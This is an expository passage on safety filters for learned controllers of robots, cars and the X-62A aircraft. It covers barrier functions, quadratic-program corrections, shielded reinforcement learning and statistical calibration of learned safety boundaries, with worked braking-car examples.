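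### Two rules on the braking car

Sue and colleagues use a switching rule. Their learned function assigns a safety value to the proposed action in the current state. If the value is above a threshold, the action goes through. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest safety value.

The correction rule instead looks for the action u closest to the requested one that satisfies the barrier condition:

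minimise (u − requested action)², subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −κh.

For many machines, the rate of change of h depends linearly on the action. The problem then has a quadratic objective and a linear constraint, so it is a *quadratic program*, which standard solvers handle quickly. If the action has several components, such as speed and turning rate, the objective is the sum of their squared changes.

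Suppose the car is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the task policy outputs a braking rate of 1 m/s². The barrier function h = d − v²/10 equals 5. When the car brakes at a, h changes at the rate −v + va/5, which here is −20 + 4a. With κ = 1 per second, this rate must be at least −κh = −5, so a must be at least 3.75. The correction rule therefore raises the braking from 1 to 3.75 m/s², while a switching rule with its threshold at h = 0 would leave it at 1 m/s² because h is still positive.

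The table shows the braking that each rule applies at 20 m/s when the policy requests 1 m/s².

| Distance to the wall | Barrier value | Switching rule | Correction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 | 1 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 45 m | 5 | 1 m/s² | 3.75 m/s² |
| 42 m | 2 | 1 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

When the car is 45 m from the wall, the switching rule lets the policy control it for another 0.3 seconds, then abruptly increases braking from 1 to 5 m/s². The correction rule brakes at 3.75 m/s² at first and at about 4.4 m/s² a second later. Under either rule, the car stops just short of the wall.

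The correction rule is gentler than switching, but it interferes earlier. At 20 m/s, it changes a request of 1 m/s² when the car is less than 56 m from the wall. The designer controls this through κ. With κ = 10 per second, the correction would start only at 41.6 m and would be almost as abrupt as a switch.

### Chattering at the threshold

A switching rule can alternate rapidly between the two controllers. Suppose the brakes can slow the car at 5.5 m/s², slightly more than the model assumes. At 20 m/s, full braking then raises h at 2 m/s, so the car soon returns above the threshold and the task policy takes over again. Its gentle braking lowers h at 16 m/s, which quickly triggers the override again. The car spends about eight times as long braking hard as braking gently. Its average deceleration is the intended 5 m/s², but the passengers feel a series of jolts.

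One remedy is a *latch*, which keeps the backup controller in charge until the system meets some further condition. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes latched filters from unlatched ones, which can switch back and forth frequently. If the car's latch requires h to reach 2 m, full braking lasts a little over a second before the policy regains control. The latch stops the rapid switching but keeps the policy from its task for longer.

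Another remedy is to mix the two commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a number λ that rises smoothly from 0, where the requested action passes unchanged, to 1, where the backup controller has full control. If the mix is a weighted average, a request of 1 m/s² and a backup command of 5 m/s² give 3 m/s² at λ = 0.5. This method doesn't require a solver or the slope of the barrier function, which takes a lot of computation for an aircraft.

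The quadratic program avoids this kind of chattering when its conditions hold. Taylor and colleagues note that its output is Lipschitz continuous, so the action cannot jump.

### When no correction is strong enough

A quadratic program has no solution if every available action breaks the barrier condition. With h = d − v²/10, this never happens while h is zero or more, because full braking always satisfies the condition. It can happen with the two-second rule, h = d − 2v. At 45 m and 20 m/s, both formulas give h = 5, but the two-second rule's h changes at a rate of −20 + 2a. The condition therefore requires braking at 7.5 m/s², more than the 5 m/s² the brakes can provide.

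Taylor and colleagues state that a valid barrier function guarantees a solution, but their definition, like some others, leaves out limits on the action.

Engineers often prevent the solver from failing by adding a *slack variable*, which lets it violate the barrier condition for a penalty. With a large penalty, the two-second rule would make the car brake at 5 m/s² and miss the required rate by 5 m/s. With the slack variable, the filter always returns an action, but the proof of safety no longer applies. Derajić uses slack variables in the filters run on real robots and evaluates them by measuring how the robot behaves.

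Learning errors can also leave the solver without a solution, even when the exact function would allow one. He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, address this by requiring a margin: from every state in the safe set, some action must lead to a state whose barrier value is at least λ inside the boundary. They prove that if the network's error never exceeds λ/2, the filter always finds an action and the system stays safe. For an error of up to 1 m, the car would need a margin of 2 m at every step, so a large error makes the filter very conservative.

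### A backup weaker than the boundary assumes

The switching rule works only if the backup controller brakes as hard as the threshold requires. Suppose the threshold comes from h = d − v²/10, but worn brakes give the backup only 4 m/s². The car that started 45 m from the wall still switches where the designer intended, at about 38.8 m and 19.7 m/s, but it hits the wall at almost 9 m/s.

Sue and colleagues raise the threshold to allow for errors in the learned value. A threshold of 10 m would save this car at 20 m/s, because it would start braking at 50 m, the distance it needs to stop. At 30 m/s it would start braking at 100 m but need 112.5 m, so it would hit the wall at 10 m/s. A fixed threshold is therefore a poor substitute for the right boundary, which is the edge of the backup controller's own safe set, d = v²/8.

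The correction rule has the same weakness. The worn brakes can still deliver the rule's first command of 3.75 m/s², but the commands soon rise above 4 m/s², and by then the car can no longer stop in time.

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) measures how often a safety filter fails when its model is wrong, using a simulated small racing car whose tyres can slip. A filter with a hand-derived barrier, written for a simpler vehicle model, was unsafe in 29 to 35% of episodes. The paper instead learns the dynamics, the controller and the barrier from data. At 4 m/s, a planner with this learned filter had no unsafe runs on 200 new track layouts, compared with 12 for the planner alone. With only 200 layouts tested, the true rate of unsafe runs with the filter could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence.

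### Replacing the solver with a formula

A quadratic program with a single linear constraint needs no solver. If the constraint is g·u ≥ c and the request is u₀, the closest permitted action is

u = u₀ + g · max(0, c − g·u₀) / |g|².

For the car at 45 m, g is 4 and c is 15. The request of 1 falls short by 15 − 4 × 1 = 11, so the formula adds 4 × 11/16 = 2.75 and gives 3.75 m/s² again.

Real robots usually have many constraints. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, October 2026) guides a four-legged robot with a laser scanner that measures clearance in 120 directions. To keep the robot out of doomed states, the filter predicts a braking manoeuvre and checks the clearance in every direction at 20 future moments, which gives 2,400 conditions. It also checks the present clearances and the limits on the commands, and requires the manoeuvre to end in a safe state.

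It combines all of these into one number with a *soft minimum*, −(1/k)·log Σ e^(−kc), where c runs over the margins and k sets the sharpness. The soft minimum is never above the true minimum, so if it is zero or more, every margin is too. For n margins, it is at most log(n)/k below the true minimum. It is also smooth, so it has a single slope that the formula above can use to compute the correction.

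The table compares this filter with three others. Times are for one decision on a graphics processor. Success means reaching the goal without a collision or fall. The simulated environments range from slightly different from the training maps to very different.

| Filter | Time per decision | Success, slight change | Success, medium change | Success, large change | Success, two real maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
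| Present clearance only, formula | not reported | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% | 56.7%, 16.7% |
| Braking test, separate conditions, solver | 30.5 ms | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Braking test, combined condition, solver | 5.7 ms | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% | not tested |
| Braking test, combined condition, formula | 2.5 ms | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% | 73.3%, 76.7% |

Looking ahead to the braking manoeuvre makes the largest difference. The last two filters should compute the same correction, so the differences in their success rates probably come from the policies trained with them. The formula's main benefit is speed. This robot chooses an action ten times a second, so even 30.5 ms would be fast enough for one robot. For 100 robots at once, as in simulated training, the solver with separate conditions needs 2.5 seconds per decision, while the formula still needs only 2.5 ms.

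Cinun and Hu prove that the filter keeps the system safe in their continuous-time model. In the most unfamiliar environment, however, 38.6% of episodes ended in a collision or a fall. The model represents the robot as a two-dimensional position and a heading that follow commands exactly, and leaves out the legs. The proof also covers the braking path only at the sampled moments. On the real maps, the robot failed to reach its goal in 15 of 60 trials.

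### Learning which actions to accept

The formula still depends on how an action changes the barrier value, which a learned function of state and action gives directly. In discrete time, the barrier condition is usually not linear in the action, so an ordinary filter must solve a harder problem. He and colleagues restrict their learned function to a quadratic in the action, which makes the closest safe action easy to find.

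One test of the filters used a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, starting from 551 states just inside the safe boundary. A policy trained by reinforcement learning stayed safe from only 36.7% of these states. A learned ordinary barrier function raised this to 39.9% and took 2.4 ms per step. The quadratic function with a built-in reserve kept every run safe and took 1 ms per step. A conventional controller that planned seven steps ahead was equally safe but took 38.5 ms. A more flexible network with the same kind of reserve kept only 92.2% of runs safe, because the solver did not always find the best action.

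*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, October 2026) uses five networks to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright for a set number of steps. It finds the slope of this prediction and applies a formula like the one above, but with the denominator changed to |g|² + σ²/p, where σ measures how much the networks' predictions differ and p is the penalty for breaking the condition.

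This makes the correction weaker when the networks disagree. For the car at 45 m, a σ²/p of 4 would reduce braking from 3.75 to 3.2 m/s². In their example run, disagreement peaks just as the predicted safety drops, which is when a strong correction matters most. They set p to 1,000, which limits the effect.

A correction rule needs earlier warning than a switch, because it uses the slope of the safety estimate and makes small changes. Ju and colleagues compared their critic with SafeFall, a predictor designed to trigger a separate controller for falling. On flat ground with random shoves, their critic detected a coming fall about 30 steps (0.6 seconds) ahead, compared with about 12 steps (0.24 seconds) for SafeFall. It missed 8% of the unsafe episodes, while SafeFall missed 16.8%. The paper reports an accuracy of only about 62% for both predictors, which does not fit with such low error rates,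 so the warning times are more informative. All these tests were in simulation.

### A network that also handles doomed states

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, also from October 2026, replace the whole correction step with a network. They first train a safety critic Q that scores each action by the smallest margin it leads to. A second network, the filter, then learns to turn a requested action into an executed one by minimising

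|executed − requested|² + λ · max(0, δ − Q),

where δ is a small reserve and λ is a large weight. If the request is safe enough, the second term is zero and the filter leaves the request alone. If it is not, the filter moves to a nearby action that the critic accepts.

The same rule works when no action is safe. An ordinary quadratic program has no solution for the car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, which cannot stop in time. With this rule, the second term stays positive for every action, so the filter moves toward the action with the highest score, which is full braking. The car still hits the wall, but its speed has dropped to 10 m/s. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained filter falls short of the best score by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest possible difference between two actions.

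They tested the filter on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep its whole body out of zones representing people. With the filter, the robot stayed out of these zones while walking in 99.95% of 4,096 episodes, compared with 80.37% without a filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. A simple barrier filter that adjusts only the walking speed was equally safe at its most cautious settings but earned less reward.

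When the testers pushed the robot, it stayed out of the protected zone in 85.45% of episodes with the learned filter, 84.52% with the best simple filter and 21.53% with no filter. The gap between the two filters is small enough to be due to chance. Their behaviour differs more clearly, since the learned filter lets the robot lose its balance and fall away from the zone.

In two smaller tasks, the network was 18 times faster than testing 1,025 random actions with the critic. In one of them, a simulated car task, the network also had no violations, while the search had violations in about 3% of episodes. Zhang and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, because both the critic and the filter can be wrong. They also demonstrated the filter on a real humanoid but did not measure its failure rate.

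### The X-62A and its 200 limits

The X-62A VISTA, the best-known aircraft to have flown with learned agents, relied on a much older kind of protection. It is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. In 2023, learned agents flew it in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights, during which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

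According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, a safety system on the X-62A monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a *safety trip* disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The system proved reliable in the late 1990s, and the test team left it unchanged for the learned agents. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially", and then slowly improve.

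The limits come from the people who built and ran the test aircraft, not from the agents' developers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* lists Calspan, a flight-testing company, as the contractor for the system that hosts experimental controllers. An older Calspan brochure says that the company's Flight Research Group provides engineering support and mentions automatic safety monitoring. Calspan's engineers therefore probably set the limits with the Air Force, though none of these sources names who chose each one. Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* calls the unmodified safety systems the ultimate way to reduce risk in AI tests.

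Hobbs and colleagues explain that the limits confine experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. This is a switching rule with a human as part of the backup, and it can be used without calculating the agent's safe set. For a car that never exceeds 30 m/s, a similar rule could switch to the backup 90 m from the wall, whatever the car's speed. This would be safe, but at 10 m/s the switch would happen 80 m earlier than necessary.

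A fixed list of limits does not depend on the agent, so the team could replace the agent's software without recalculating anything. But the list protects only against the dangers its designers included. For a planned formation flight with a learned controller, Hobbs and colleagues added a separate quadratic-program filter to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, but does not say how often the automatic trips activated. The result is encouraging, though it does not show where the agents' own safety boundary lies.

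Singletary and colleagues later tested a derived boundary on the same aircraft. Their system continually predicts whether a backup manoeuvre could still return the aircraft to normal flight without breaking a limit, and it blends in that manoeuvre as the boundary approaches. In 14 scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. A human pilot gave the commands in all these tests. With only 14 scenarios, the true failure rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence.

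In April 2026 the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School flew the X-62A with an autonomous agent from an outside supplier and tested new protections meant to keep such agents within limits set by the operator. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the flights are complete, but not how often the protections intervened.

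## Training a policy behind the boundary

When a shield or filter runs during training, the policy learns from the reward for the executed action, which may differ from the one it selected. The filter then acts as part of the environment. In the car example, if the policy selects weak braking near the wall, the filter applies strong braking instead.

### Fewer failures and fewer wasted trials

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured the benefits on a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone. The drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds within limits on position, speed and tilt. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break them. At every step, the filter searched for a safe plan covering the next 20 steps and changed the requested action as little as possible. The team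 also subtracted a penalty from the reward for each correction and started episodes only where the filter could find a safe plan, so no training time went to doomed states.

These measures cut the share of training steps in which the drone broke a limit from 82.8% to 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because the team let the filter exceed the limits slightly when it found no other solution. The policy also needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, out of a possible 250. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so needing fewer steps helps mainly where steps are slow or expensive, as on a real drone.

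The policy also adapted to being corrected. A policy trained without the filter earned 222 on its own but only 200 when the team added the filter afterwards. One trained with the filter earned 214 with it, and its commands changed less abruptly. The advantage was smaller over a policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for breaking limits, which earned 210 once filtered.

How much a filter speeds up learning depends on the task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tested two tasks with a simulated car. In one, the car had to circle fast inside a square wall, and a reliable filter made learning much faster. In the other, the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and the filter helped less. The shortest route to the goal often avoids the pillars anyway, so the filter had fewer useless attempts to prevent.

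### Dependence on the filter

A filter that corrects a policy's unsafe requests also removes its incentive to stop making them. When the car is 45 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, the correction rule from the braking example applies at least 3.75 m/s² of braking. Requests for 0, 1 and 3 m/s² therefore all produce the same braking, the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. A policy improves by comparing the results of different actions, so it can't learn to prefer one of these requests over another. It may keep requesting no braking at all, in which case the car would hit the wall at 20 m/s if someone removed the filter.

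The drone shows how large this effect can be. The policy that earned 214 with its filter earned 31 without it.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested the same question on a two-player version of the game Snake. Each snake tries to collect its own apples first or to make the other snake crash into it. At each crossing, a shield with a fixed risk limit blocks directions that are too likely to lead to a collision soon. The agents trained for 270,000 steps with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action. Each then played 1,000 games without the shield and 1,000 with it.

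They tried to fix this with an *informed shield*, which gives the agent a reward of −100 for every blocked action, so the agent learns that the action is bad without executing it. The table shows results for agents whose rewards encouraged them to take risks.

| Training | Games won without the shield | Games won with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% risk limit | 698 | 906 |
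| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

When the agents played without a shield, the one that had also trained without one won most often. A snake can also lose by collecting its apples too slowly, but the collision counts followed the same pattern. Results were similar for agents with a more cautious reward scheme, although for them the informed shield with the 1% limit led to clearly fewer collisions than the ordinary shield. The table lists one result per setting, so luck in training could explain some of the differences.

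Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the informed shield fell short because it penalises actions that might lead to a crash several moves later. An unprotected agent is penalised when it crashes, so the cause is easier to learn. Another possible reason is that a shielded agent rarely sees dangerous positions, so after one risky move without the shield it has little experience of how to escape.

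With the shield on, all four agents won between 906 and 925 games. Training behind a shield therefore did little harm as long as the shield stayed on, and Könighofer and colleagues conclude that it should remain in place.

### Penalising corrections

For continuous actions, the usual remedy is to reduce the reward in proportion to the size of the correction:

reward − α · |requested action − executed action|².

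For the car at 45 m, where the filter brakes at 3.75 m/s², a request for 1 m/s² receives a penalty of 7.56α and a request for 3 m/s² receives a penalty of 0.56α. The policy can now learn which request is closer to safe.

In principle, this penalty doesn't lower the best achievable reward, because a policy can request the safe action that the filter would have executed anyway and get the same result without a penalty. But a policy adds random variation to its actions while it learns, so it triggers corrections when it operates close to the boundary. A large α then encourages it to stay farther away than necessary. The drone results of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues fit this explanation.

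| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

At α = 10, removing the filter no longer lowered the average return, although results varied more than three times as much. The return measures only how well the drone follows its path. All the policies still broke limits without the filter, though less often at larger α.

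A designer can also build the filter into the policy, so that training takes into account how the executed action changes with the request. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same as when the filter is part of the environment. Action aliasing remains, because the calculated slope is exactly zero wherever changing the request leaves the executed action the same. When the filter is part of the environment, the policy learns from an estimated value function, and small errors in that estimate can by chance give the policy a direction to move in. In their experiments, aliasing therefore did more damage when the filter was part of the policy. With a suitable penalty, however, building the filter into the policy matched or outperformed leaving it in the environment on a range of tasks.

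### A humanoid robot that runs without its filter

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a barrier-function filter only during training. They argue that noisy sensors and limited computing power make a filter hard to run on a humanoid robot. They combine the filter with a penalty that grows with both how far a requested action falls short of the barrier condition and how much the filter changes it.

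The first experiments tested the parts separately on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows success rates in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

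When run without the filter, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than one with no safety training. The penalty seems to be what lets a policy work unfiltered, since training with both the penalty and the filter raised success by less than one percentage point over training with the penalty alone. With random disturbances, success was 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the penalty alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training and made learning faster. Even after training with both, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to about 7%.

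The team then trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it on the real robot without a filter. For obstacle avoidance, the filter used in training treated the robot as a point with a chosen walking velocity. For stairs, it used the distance between the swinging foot and the edge of the next step. The real robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high without seeing them. With a policy trained without the safety measures, the robot caught its feet on the steps and stumbled.

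These demonstrations show that a policy can retain useful safe behaviour after training, but Yang and colleagues report no failure rate for the real robot. They prove that a filter designed for continuous time almost preserves the barrier guarantee in a simulator with short time steps. The proof assumes a point that can change velocity instantly and a filter that stays on, so it does not cover a humanoid running without a filter.

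### When filtering costs no performance

Many researchers have assumed that a filter must limit how well a policy can eventually perform. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that this is not so if the filter is *perfect*. A perfect filter meets two conditions at every state in the best-possible safe set:

- It always executes an action that is certain to keep the system in the set.
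- It never changes an action that already does so.

The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts inside the set, that rewards are bounded, and that the transitions, rewards and filter do not change over time. Under these assumptions, the system never fails during training, and any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter. If the learned policy comes within ε of the best return possible with the filter, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return any safe policy can achieve.

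The best return achievable with a perfect filter equals the best return of any safe policy. A safe policy never triggers a perfect filter, so it earns the same return with or without one. The best filtered return is therefore at least as high as the best safe return. It cannot be higher, because a filtered policy executes only safe actions and so behaves like some safe policy.

Both conditions on the filter matter. Suppose the car starts 200 m from the wall at its top speed of 20 m/s and must reach the wall and stop there in as little time as possible. A perfect filter lets it hold its top speed until it is 40 m away, so the trip takes 8 + 4 = 12 seconds. A filter that enforces d ≥ v²/5 is also safe, but it makes the car start braking at 80 m, so the trip takes 6 + 8 = 14 seconds. Training cannot recover those two seconds. If the filter instead enforces a boundary too close to the wall, the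 car can crash.

The theorem is compatible with the Snake results because it requires the filter to stay on after training. It also concerns final performance, not how quickly a policy learns. It does not cover shields that accept a small risk, because it assumes a perfect filter, which allows no risk.

### What imperfect filters cost

Zhang and colleagues tested a system that comes close to the theorem's conditions. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay between −1 and 1, but it earns the most reward at −2 and 2. The best safe behaviour is therefore to go up to either limit and stop. The system is simple enough that the best controller can be calculated exactly. In the table, a return closer to zero is better.

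| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, calculated exactly | −219.4 | 100% |
| Policy trained with an exact barrier function | −219.4 | 100% |
| Policy and filter learned together | −220.6 | 100% |
| Policy trained with a simplified barrier, cautious setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Policy trained with a simplified barrier, bold setting | −187.5 | 0% |

As the theorem predicts, training with an exact filter barely lowered the return. The simplified barrier, which ignores the limit on acceleration, lowered it by about 10% at its conservative setting. At its permissive setting, the policy earned more reward by leaving the safe region in every episode.

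A learned filter can still reduce safety violations. In the two car tasks from *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, the car had more than 40 sensor readings, far too many for an exact calculation. A filter that relied on a learned safety critic allowed some violations during training, but two methods without a filter had more. Another filter accepted an action only after simulating the backup controller and checking that the car could stop. It had no violations in five training runs per task.

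Policies trained with either filter achieved at least as high a return as those trained without one. In the circling task, the simulation-based filter led to a higher return than the critic did. The theorem does not guarantee these results, because neither filter is known to be as permissive as possible.

A filter learned from scratch starts out much further from perfect. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trains a filter inside a learned model of the system to avoid both failures and states where the model is uncertain. The first filter is therefore very restrictive. As the policy collects data, the model becomes reliable in more states, and the next filter allows more.

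On a cart-pole and a simulated walking robot, this reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with the other methods tested. But a similar method without a filter earned a higher return on both. The walking robot's return stopped improving early, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of enlarging the reliable region in a 17-dimensional state space.

### Boundaries that become outdated

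Training also moves any boundary that depends on the policy being trained. If an update makes the gentle task policy brake at 2 m/s² instead of 2.5, its own boundary at 20 m/s moves from 80 to 100 m. A map that still shows 80 m has a false-safe error at every distance between 80 and 100 m. If the update instead raises braking to 4 m/s², the boundary moves to 50 m and the old map is merely conservative. After every update, a designer would also have to repeat any proofs about the network's actions, such as those of Corsi and colleagues.

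A filter built on the old boundary can stay valid after a policy update if the designer keeps a copy of the old policy as the backup controller. The update removes only the guarantee that the task policy is safe within that boundary without the filter.

The best-possible boundary does not depend on the policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* points out that a filter based on this boundary can be computed once and reused for any number of task policies, as long as the transitions and the failure set stay the same.

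Zhang and colleagues tested whether a learned filter can be reused in this way by freezing a finished filter and training a new policy with it. Their method, FAITH, normally trains the policy and the filter together, and its critic estimates the best-possible boundary. For the point on a line, the return was −221.1 with the frozen filter and −220.6 with joint training. In a simulated car task, the return was 18.5 with the frozen filter and 19.2 with joint training, and every episode was safe in both cases. With three training runs per method, these differences are too small to show that joint training is better.

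Whether the policy trained through a filter at all mattered much more. When the team trained the policy without the filter's corrections and added the filter afterwards, the return in the car task fell to 9.0 and 1.6% of episodes became unsafe.

A network's estimate of the best-possible boundary can still get worse during training. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer failures and near-failures, so a critic trained only on recent data may forget what it learned about those states (*catastrophic forgetting*). Zhang and colleagues therefore train the critic and filter on samples from a large store of past experience that includes old unsafe and near-boundary states.

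They also let the backup controller choose the actions during some training runs, so that the critic learns from the results. Without these runs, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98% for the car and to 84% for the point on a line, where results varied widely between training runs. They don't report a separate test of how much the old data contributes.

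## Calibrating a learned boundary, including one drawn from camera images

The learned boundary is fixed once training ends, so a designer can use trials held out of training to measure how often it is wrong. These trials can support a claim about how often the filtered system will fail, but they cannot prove the boundary correct at every state.

### How many trials a claim needs

A car that fails with probability p per run completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 299, that probability is just under 5%, so a designer who observes 299 clean runs can claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. After 100 clean runs, the designer can rule out only rates above about 3% with the same confidence. The earlier limit of 19% for the X-62A's 14 scenarios comes from the same formula.

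A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473, and two failures raise it to 628. In general, after k failures in N runs, one looks for the failure rate ε at which k or fewer failures would be very unlikely:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The true rate is then at most ε with confidence 1 − β.

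Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, applies this to a simulated car that meets a person crossing the road. The car uses the person's movements to infer where they are going and whether they are walking or riding a Segway. Its filter then accounts only for movements that fit this inference. The car failed in 438 of 20,000 runs (2.19%). With 99.999% confidence, the true failure rate is at most 2.66%.

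Most failures happened after the car wrongly inferred what the person would do. In 475 runs the person did something the car had ruled out, and 338 of those runs failed. The other 19,525 runs had 100 failures, a rate of 0.5%. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the car's inference would be correct, and limited the claim to starts that passed this check. A new set of 20,000 runs from such starts had 107 failures, which lowers the limit to 0.79%. In a test of the classifier, about 5% of starts did not pass. The car would have to hand control to its driver or use a more cautious filter in those cases.

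The person in these runs always followed the same policy, which Hu had trained to cause accidents. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause fewer failures, but the calculation applies only to the policy used in the test.

Repeated testing can also undermine the claim. Suppose a designer changes a filter after each failed test and retests it until a batch of 299 runs finishes without a failure. If the failure rate stays at 1% despite the changes, each batch still has a 5% chance of having no failures. The chance of getting at least one such batch in 20 tries is about 64%.

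### Conformal prediction step by step

Counting failures evaluates a finished filter. *Conformal prediction* uses held-out cases earlier, to choose the filter's threshold. For the braking car, it could work as follows:

1. Make 99 held-out runs and pick one state at random from each.
2. Record the safety value that the network predicts for that state.
3. Let the backup controller take over there, and record the smallest margin that really occurs.
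4. Give the state a score equal to the amount by which the prediction was too high, or 0 if it was not too high.
5. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest, for example 6 m.
6. Subtract 6 m from every later prediction, and switch to the backup controller when the result is zero or less.

For n cases and an accepted error rate α, step 5 takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If α = 0.05 and there are fewer than 19 cases, that position is past the end of the list, so no threshold can support the claim.

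This works because the score of a new case from the same source as the other 99 is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. With a probability of at least 95%, it is among the lowest 95, which means the prediction was too high by no more than 6 m. The cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Step 1 takes only one state from each run because neighbouring states in a run resemble each other. The argument holds for any network, but a poor one receives a larger correction.

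The 95% is an average over new cases and over all the calibration samples that the designer might have drawn. The threshold set from one particular sample may cover more or less than 95% of new cases. With 99 calibration cases, this coverage has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points across samples. With 9,999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 0.2 points.

The 95% guarantee is an average over all cases, so it doesn't apply to each state separately. If 2% of the cases are on ice, the network can misclassify all of them and the average can still reach 95%. The guarantee also no longer holds if the car later drives on ice more often than it did in the sample. It applies to single predictions rather than whole runs. A run of 200 steps contains 200 predictions, and one bad prediction may be enough to cause a crash.

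### Five calibrated filters and their combination

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, calibrated filters in this way for a simulated highway. A car had to overtake a slower vehicle while another came toward it, and the task controller ignored both vehicles. The team trained five safety critics, each with its own backup policy, which differed only in their random starting weights, and calibrated each critic on 10,000 states with an accepted error rate of 6%.

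The table lists the critics by the size of the correction they needed. A violation is a collision or leaving the road, and each row covers 50 runs.

| Filter | Correction | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Critic 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Critic 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Critic 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Critic 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Critic 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| All five, new choice of backup at every step | each critic's own | 4% |
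| All five, same backup until the danger passes | each critic's own | 6% |

Every filter helped, but those whose critics needed the largest corrections also had the most violations. The size of the correction showed which critics were poor, but applying it did not make up for their errors.

Violation rates did not fall consistently when the team lowered the accepted error rate, although this makes a filter switch to its backup policy earlier and should make it safer. Chance may explain part of the result, since one violation in 50 runs is 2%. The team also suspects that the backup policies handled early switches poorly because they had trained mainly in states close to danger and had rarely encountered the states where they took over.

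The combined filter lets the task controller continue if at least one critic's corrected value is positive. Otherwise, it uses the backup policy of the critic with the highest value. The combined filter had violations in two of 50 runs (4%), compared with an average of 8.4% for the individual critics, but it did no better than the best critic. Its true violation rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence, so 50 runs are too few to rank it against the better critics.

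Calibrating each critic separately does not calibrate the combination. If each corrected value is too high in 6% of cases and the errors are independent, at least one of the five is too high in about 27% of cases, and one overestimate is enough to let a dangerous action through. The calibration runs also used a different threshold from the final filter, so the car visited different states. Tabbara and colleagues therefore base their claim about safety over a whole run on a second stage. They run the finished filter from new starting states and count the failures.

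### A stopping threshold for camera images

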